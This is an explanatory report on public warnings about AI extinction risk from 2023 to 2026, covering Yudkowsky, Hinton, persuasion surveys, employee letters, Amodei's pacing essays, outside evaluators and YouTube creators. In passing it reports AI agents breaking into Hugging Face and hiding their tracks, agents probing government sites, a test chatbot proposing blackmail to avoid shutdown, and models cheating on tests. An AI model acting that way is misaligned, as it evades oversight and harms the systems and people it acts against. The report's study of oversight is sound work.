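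He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

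The article reached the White House within a day. Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter. She answered that the administration had published a blueprint on AI the previous October and had a "comprehensive process" under way. Then he read out Yudkowsky's prediction and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records that she and the room laughed and that she thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", an American journalist held in Russia.

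This is the best-documented case of officials laughing off an AI warning. But Jean-Pierre answered both questions with the same reply about the comprehensive process, so the more moderate letter drew no stronger policy response from her. Doocy's delivery also contributed to the laughter.

The argument changed as others repeated it. Doocy then asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, although a machine need not be self-aware to pursue the wrong goal. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, presented Doocy's summary of the article as a direct quotation from Yudkowsky. Futurism described the proposal as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", which was Futurism's own phrase and omitted who was supposed to shut it down.

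Nobody has published a count of the article's readers. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread on it, also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one user gave TIME's print readership as 1.6 million. That is an upper limit for the print edition, because few people read every page of a magazine. Another user noticed that Jeff Bezos had just followed Yudkowsky on Twitter, but following an account takes little effort, and people also follow those they disagree with.

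### Hinton from 2023 to 2026

Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 was highly newsworthy because he had done pioneering work on neural networks, the technology behind the current systems, and was now warning against it. He had worked at Google since it bought his start-up in 2013, and he gave up his posts as vice president and engineering fellow so that he could speak freely, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). At 75 he was giving up less than a younger employee would have, but leaving freed him from the suspicion executives face when they warn about their own products. A Nobel Prize in physics in 2024 added to his standing. The news of his departure did not noticeably frighten Americans, judging by the Rethink Priorities polls.

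Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September 2026. The speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Cotra had investigated an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. Hinton called the incident a "little Chernobyl".

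The briefing was closed, so the public knows only what participants told reporters afterwards. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), relaying NBC News, quotes Hinton's answer on how long lawmakers had left: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He said AI had begun to design better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. The one-year figure was the headline in Korea and in Greece, where Fourlis's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) covered the briefing for HuffPost.

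Almost everyone who came was a Democrat. Elizabeth Warren said there were only minutes left to gain meaningful control of the agents. The one Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, said even a 1% chance of AI becoming a separate and superior species deserved serious attention, but he thought Congress was not ready to attempt a worldwide solution.

The briefing had little to do with the several bills under discussion that week. Sanders, who announced one to ban artificial superintelligence, had organised the briefing himself and had been warning for years about AI's effects on jobs, children and the concentration of power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had written theirs in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the government order a shutdown. Kennedy tried to pass a similar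 bill quickly, but Rand Paul, another Republican, refused the unanimous consent it needed. Senate leaders had reopened talks on older proposals, which SBS also attributes to the break-in. Hinton may have made some of these lawmakers more determined, but they already had a reason to act.

Hinton's answer could also undermine later warnings. If September 2027 passes without a disaster, opponents will quote his answer. He can reply that he meant how long Congress had to act, and that the harm might come later, but few people will remember the distinction.

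### What one article or video does to the people who see it

None of these cases shows whether people who saw or heard the warnings changed their minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on the subject, tried to measure this with real news items. In December 2022 it ran ten surveys of 50 people each, recruiting American and Dutch participants through the online platform Prolific. Each participant answered some questions, read or watched one item, and answered again. The items included a CNN clip about Hawking's warning, a video of Elon Musk, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

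The researchers asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. They counted someone's awareness as raised if AI newly appeared on the list or moved up it. The share of people whose awareness rose averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

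The 26% to 64% result is less reliable than the change in the average estimate. Someone who has just read about extinction by AI will easily think of AI when asked to list causes of extinction, even if the article left them unconvinced. The scoring also counted people who ranked AI lower after reading as unaffected, so careless answers could only increase the number of successes. Otto admits in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that not every participant in the Observatory's surveys takes the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other. The change in the average estimate doesn't have this scoring flaw, because people who lowered their estimates pull it down.

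Respondents changed their answers within minutes of seeing an item, but without a control group the surveys cannot show how much of the change came from persuasion, rather than from respondents giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted or from answering twice. The sample was also unusual. A reader who commented on the Existential Risk Observatory study pointed out that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general.

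Nobody knows whether the effect lasted, because the researchers never followed up with the participants. They cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but they did not test whether this holds for AI.

In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. Two of them came from TIME, namely Yudkowsky's article and one by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and Otto Barten, who directs the Observatory. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* gives these results:

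| Item | Raised awareness | Rise in average extinction estimate | Rise in concern (0 to 10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Barten and Yampolskiy's article raised the extinction estimate by only about 4 points, though it raised concern as much as Yudkowsky's did.

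The researchers concluded that trusted outlets work better. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME had some trust in that outlet, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the Fox video raised the extinction estimate about as much as The Economist's item did. With 50 people, chance alone can move a figure like 48% by 14 points in either direction, so the order of the top four rows is meaningless. The items also differed in length, speaker and argument, any of which could explain the gaps. Readers of the first study likewise offered different explanations for why the CNN clip did unusually well. One credited Hawking's reputation, and another credited the fluent delivery of the writer James Barrat, who also appears in it.

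The Observatory's more persuasive evidence that the idea is spreading comes from people who had not just seen a warning. The share of Americans who put AI among their three most likely causes of extinction before seeing any item rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later and 24% in the most recent round. Otto calls the method rough, and the figures don't show which article, speech or product launch caused the rise.

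### A book and a Harvard audience

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Its title sums up the argument in six words, so even people who never open the book learn its claim. A book also gives its authors a reason to appear in places that would not invite them just to repeat an opinion. Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube, interviewed one of them on his personal channel. Green says he takes the view seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

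Soares also spoke at Harvard by invitation on 11 March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of two audience surveys. About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 completed the survey before the event and 113 completed the one after it, and the researchers could match the responses of 89 people who completed both.

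They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The average rose by 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which exaggerates the change because each of those ranges is 20 points wide. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range as before, 29 went up and 6 went down.

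The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement with the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Went up | Same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
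| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about it. The newcomers probably moved further because the arguments were new to them, whereas people who knew the subject had already taken those arguments into account. A lower starting point does not explain the difference, since the groups began with similar estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been more receptive to the counterarguments Kestin raised. But the experts' fall of 4 points comes from two people out of ten, which could easily be chance, and these respondents had labelled themselves experts.

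These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their answers beforehand show that they were an unusual group. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question, though it did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. About 70% of American voters agreed with the extinction statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The 70% median after the talk therefore applies only to this audience and can't be generalized to Harvard or the public.

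Self-selection also makes it hard to generalize the size of the shift to other people. People who come to a talk are willing to listen, and more reluctant listeners might have shifted less, or in the opposite direction. But an audience that already agrees has little room to shift further, especially on the question where 93% agreed beforehand. Forty people who answered before the talk had no matching answer afterwards, and if unimpressed people were more likely to leave early, the measured average shift is too large.

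Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people answered while still at his event. Anonymity reduces the pressure to please him but doesn't remove it. He and Kestin take the rise in confidence as a sign that people really changed their minds, because those who raised their estimates also tended to feel surer of them. But someone answering out of politeness would also report a higher estimate and more confidence. The study had no control group or later survey, so the talk's lasting effect is as uncertain as that of the Observatory's articles.

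### Does absolute language invite dismissal or violence?

Campaigners who share Yudkowsky's worry disagree about his tone. In the *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thread, one user expected the TIME article to alienate people and damage the whole field's credibility. Another user tested this by sending the article to four thoughtful friends outside the field. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but thought that experts' fears justified slowing down. Another found the article overwrought and its argument incomplete, but still wanted safeguards. The sample is tiny, but these reactions fit the Observatory's finding that the bluntest article produced the largest rise in estimates of extinction risk.

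So readers can dislike the tone and still move towards agreeing with the conclusion. The greater danger may be a later loss of credibility. Another user warned that if everyone is told to expect death and several years pass without a catastrophe, people will assume the doomsayers were overreacting and will be harder to alarm next time.

The users argued most about the airstrikes. Defenders compared them to enforcing a ban on biological weapons. They also pointed to Israel's attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a full war. Critics answered that neither country had nuclear weapons, whereas China does, and that bombing states that never joined a treaty goes beyond enforcing it. One critic thought the plan made sense only for someone as certain of doom as Yudkowsky, and that anyone who put the risk below 20%, as most AI experts do, should consider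 it insane.

In 2026 the dispute moved from state violence to private violence after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

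The attack is established, but the suspect's role in it was still an allegation at the time of that report, and an account in his name does not prove that he wrote the posts. Even if he did, posting about a book doesn't show that the book drove him to attack anyone. Lehane also had an interest in making the accusation, since OpenAI backs political groups that use the word "doomers" against advocates of stricter rules. He could still be right, but his interest is a reason to ask for evidence.

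Three years earlier, in the TIME article, Yudkowsky had asked governments to use force against data centres to uphold an international ban. He nowhere suggested that private individuals attack people. The book's title also implies an argument against such attacks. If disaster follows when *anyone* builds superintelligence, attacking one executive achieves nothing, because his company and its rivals will carry on.

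That answers the charge that the authors called for violence, but Lehane's accusation is broader. Someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill his children may not consider whether an attack would help. Other movements have faced the same problem, and a single attack with a disputed motive cannot show whether this book made violence more likely. Softer wording might lower the risk, but authors who expect everyone to die would then be understating their beliefs to the public.

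## Warnings from inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies see test results, internal messages and unreleased models that professors and journalists do not. They may also lose their jobs, their shares and their prospects in a small industry if they criticise their employers in public. Both facts give people a reason to listen to them. Chief executives know the systems too, but they may gain from making them sound powerful. Critics pointed this out as soon as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023.

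Inside knowledge also has limits. An engineer who watched a model cheat on a test knows something the public doesn't, but she can't infer from it whether such models will cause human extinction or how China would respond to an American slowdown. Some employees were worried about AI before they had any inside knowledge, and chose their employer for its reputation for safety. Confidentiality agreements also often stop employees from showing their evidence, so readers can't check it.

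### The right to warn

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. The company then released most former employees from the promise. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, left the same month. VentureBeat reported that their departures added to concerns about the company's safety policies.

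In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. The group listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. They wanted to be free to talk about these dangers, but didn't ask anyone to slow down.

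The signatories argued that AI companies know most about the risks and have financial reasons to keep that knowledge to themselves. As long as governments have no effective oversight, the staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But their contracts let them raise a concern only with the company that might be causing it. Whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. They asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, tolerate open criticism, and give staff an anonymous way to reach regulators and independent experts.

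OpenAI pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, The Decoder reported. Altman sat on the committee, so an employee worried about his decisions would have been complaining partly to him. OpenAI had announced the committee a week before the letter and had dropped the exit agreements after the Vox report, so the letter caused neither change.

In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on advanced AI that protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law closes part of the gap the signatories described, but legislators had begun work on an earlier AI safety bill months before the letter came out.

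Some OpenAI staff later criticised the company under their own names. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, which covers the firing of Korbak and two others.

### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. On X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said he was leaving the industry. According to NDTV,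 he left before his shares had vested, so leaving probably cost him money.

Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier that year partly because of its reputation for safety. He still thought its efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article relaying the Wall Street Journal's account. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

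He also tried to explain why people would build something they think might kill them. According to a Turkish translation of the thread, Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had never really absorbed the danger. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood it but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to build it first.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The 10% is his own estimate, and outsiders cannot check how he reached it. His admission about the plan is better evidence, because he leads that work and has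 every reason to present it favourably.

Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow the race by itself. A worried researcher who leaves also gives up his influence inside the company, and his replacement may worry less. Coxon asked researchers who stayed to consider using the moment to demand different conditions. Neither company announced a change in response, and no law followed. But according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the resignation reached people who had paid little attention before, including lawmakers.

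### The employees' letter of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies took the less drastic step of signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July. It says the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. Society may therefore "need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

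Such tools might give each company the assurance about its competitors that the 2023 pause letter could not. The signatories did not say whether anyone should use the tools.

Signing was safer than it had been in 2024 because some executives signed too. They included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Amodei and two of his co-founders, and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the list made on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. About 24% were anonymous, compared with 46% of those who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, so many people still preferred not to be named even though executives had signed.

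The total had reached 1,224 signatures a day later, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, and Willison reported 1,324 soon afterwards. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading companies. Nobody knows how many of the rest disagreed and how many never got round to signing.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, but it asked the government to act, so endorsing it did not require either company to change anything. In September, the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This was the closest thing to a government response, but it followed a summer of such incidents, and nothing links it to the letter. The letter's effect on public debate is easier to trace, because Amodei adopted its title and argument that same month.

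### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that went further than the letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he wrote (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

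Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn what can go wrong from current models, and he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. His argument implies that companies will always start slowing down late if researchers can learn enough only from models that can already do serious harm.

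He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since it could not take the other two alone.

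Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, since AI can speed up research inside a company without being released. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

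President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. These were discouraging first reactions, since the third step most needs the cooperation of the US and Chinese governments, but the two governments agreed on the incident hotline less than two weeks later.

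Two news articles also misreported the July attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei's essay called "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described it as a joint project between the two companies, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an experiment.

### What became of the pledges

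On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Trump had refused a slowdown two weeks earlier. The accord is close to Amodei's first step, but no court can enforce it.

Around 1 October OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and a third safety researcher, Mikita Balesni. All three had recently publicly voiced alarm. Two had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses AI risks and took part in the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety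 researchers* (2026) quotes his post in full. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing, and the company has not published its evidence. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the firings may make its remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators, who will miss a great deal if nobody talks to them. The three warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and still intended to bring evaluators in.

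The companies had meanwhile been bargaining over what evaluators could publish. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over this for fear of leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The two companies ended up with different arrangements:

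| | Anthropic, from 15 October | OpenAI, from 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees; two other organisations with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | What each agreed study needs, such as source code and training data |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; restrictions on talking to staff |
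| Publication | METR can publish, subject to redactions that it may publicly question | Reports to come |

Anthropic's version came closer to what Amodei had promised, but its limits soon affected what METR could publish. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The public knows about the redactions because METR had secured the right to report them.

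On the same day, METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the danger of AI systems automating AI research, which Anthropic had covered in its August risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

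OpenAI's programme fell further short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody could read internal Slack. Apollo Research's assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI has not approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

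ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI's announcement tied the programme to the White House Accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz suspected the company was retreating from that pledge.

The law has changed less than company practice. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, but the incidents themselves prompted the suit. No federal law of the kind Amodei wanted existed when he outlined one that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His proposal would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building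 its own successors without people), and pacing of the most advanced AI.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Before Amodei's September essay, Quartz had said that his January 2026 essay read partly as "a positioning statement". Some people already suspected in 2023 that such warnings advertise the product, and that suspicion grew in September because Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers to sell shares to the public.

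Critics also suspect AI companies of shaping regulation in their own favour, and can point to specific policies. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so limiting the pace of development could preserve their lead. A company with tens of billions in revenue can afford audits more easily than a start-up can. In July Anthropic did not sign an industry letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Such a crackdown has a safety rationale, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales.

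Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express more fear in private, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If the warnings were only a sales pitch, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon is a single witness, but he had left the industry and had no product to sell. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence also seems hard to explain as a pitch to future shareholders.

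The companies have also made some sacrifices. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported, and it shelved a release planned for October after internal safety tests, according to Reuters. These decisions suggest that OpenAI's warnings weren't only publicity. But the company was under investigation and had just suffered several embarrassing incidents, so it may have been protecting itself from lawsuits as much as the public from AI. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic who shares the worry about extinction, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is sometimes true, but says that at other times Anthropic doesn't do the right thing.

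The evaluators' reports fit both the view that the companies' warnings are sincere and the view that they are marketing. Anthropic let METR contradict it in public, which is hard to explain as marketing. But an early warning about models capable of automating research also advertises those models. The redactions certainly keep trade secrets from competitors, and may also keep dangerous knowledge from reckless developers.

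Amodei's legislative proposals count against the charge that he wants regulation to protect his company. A company seeking protection would normally want one weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with the rules.

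This suggests that the executives mostly believe their warnings but put their secrets and their lead first whenever these conflict with safety. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", so people can support rules that don't depend on his good intentions whether they think he is sincere or selling something. Such rules are harder to write, however. Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them, and notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another for its own use.

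## Individual creators on YouTube, podcasts and short video

Newspapers report what Hinton and Amodei say because of who they are. Someone who isn't famous can post a video without an editor's permission, and YouTube or TikTok will show it to many more people if enough viewers click on it and keep watching. But the creator has to hold the attention of people who mostly came for something else.

Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, on his own channel and as a guest on the computer science channel Computerphile. Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel that tells dramatic stories about AI and had more than 300,000 subscribers by April 2026. Michaël Trazzi publishes long interviews on his channel The Inside View, and in June 2025 he began posting roughly one short clip a day on TikTok, mostly cut from other people's interviews. *Early work on "GiveWell for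 AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to calculate how much attention each dollar spent on such videos buys. All three creators joined the discussion under the post.

### From a research paper to a request

Many of these videos begin with a research paper. At an event for creators in Berkeley, which The Philadelphia Inquirer covered, speakers recommended looking for ideas in such papers, including those from the AI companies they want governments to regulate. Creators then have to put the ideas into ordinary words. One speaker, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, said that phrases like "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. When he meets strangers in bars and airports, he tells them "I think we might all die", and they ask him to explain.

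The title is most of what people see before they decide whether to click. Spartz made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot proposed blackmail to prevent its own shutdown. Hardly anyone watched it at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video went on to reach 10 million views.

YouTube and TikTok tend to recommend each person videos that similar people clicked on and kept watching, so a video that people leave at once stops spreading. Trazzi found that his clips of 10 to 20 seconds got few views on TikTok, while six of his ten best performers ran for more than a minute. Another user in the discussion thought that even a clip of under a minute was worth making, because someone who watches it will then find more videos on the subject in their feed.

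Creators told Abramovitch that people watch about a third of a video on average. Trazzi's figures were 40% for a good 12-minute video and 12% for his most popular podcasts. Viewers can still spend more time on a long video, since 12% of a three-hour podcast is over 20 minutes and 40% of a 12-minute video is less than five.

Trazzi's most successful TikTok had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people watched it to the end, and about 11,000, fewer than 1 in 100 viewers, began following him. Followers matter more to him than other viewers because they are likely to see his next video too.

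The last step is to ask viewers to act. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a whole video urging viewers to email their representatives about AI. According to Trazzi, who had spoken to the British campaign group ControlAI, the video led to 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, got far more views but fewer emails. Trazzi thinks this was because it discussed AI risk in general and only included a link for viewers who wanted to act. Some people may have sent several emails, so the share of viewers who acted may be below 1 in 40, but that can't explain such a large difference between the two videos.

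### The price of a minute

GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for publishing the calculations behind its recommendations. Abramovitch and Chen wanted something similar for AI safety, and they started with YouTube because the data were easiest to get. Their unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person, which they adjust for quality and divide by cost:

**quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost**

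Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and an audience of only the US president might count as a billion, though most channels should fall between 1 and 10. Qf, or fidelity, combines how well a video conveys its message with how important the message is, and Miles's average video is set at 1. Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match. An evaluator who wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video about a pause 0.5.

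Cost includes the value of unpaid work. Spartz had spent $100,000 on all his videos, plus about a year of his time, which he and Abramovitch valued at another $100,000. One video by AI in Context, a channel run by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, cost about $126,000, more than half of it for staff time.

Abramovitch had to estimate the figures for Miles, who had not yet replied. A script multiplied the views of each video on Miles's channel by its length and by an assumed 33% watched, which gave 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Abramovitch put the cost at $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which works out to 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. Multiplying by 12 for audience quality and by 1 for each of the other two factors raises this to about 379.

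Miles then supplied different figures. YouTube's own records showed 46.4 million minutes on his channel, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile. He also believed that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. His score depends heavily on which of these figures go into the formula:

| Viewing time counted | Cost counted | Viewer-minutes per dollar | After multiplying by 12 |
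|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate for the channel, 31.6 million minutes | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| YouTube's records for the channel, 46.4 million minutes | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| Channel and Computerphile, 143.7 million minutes | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| Channel and Computerphile, 143.7 million minutes | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

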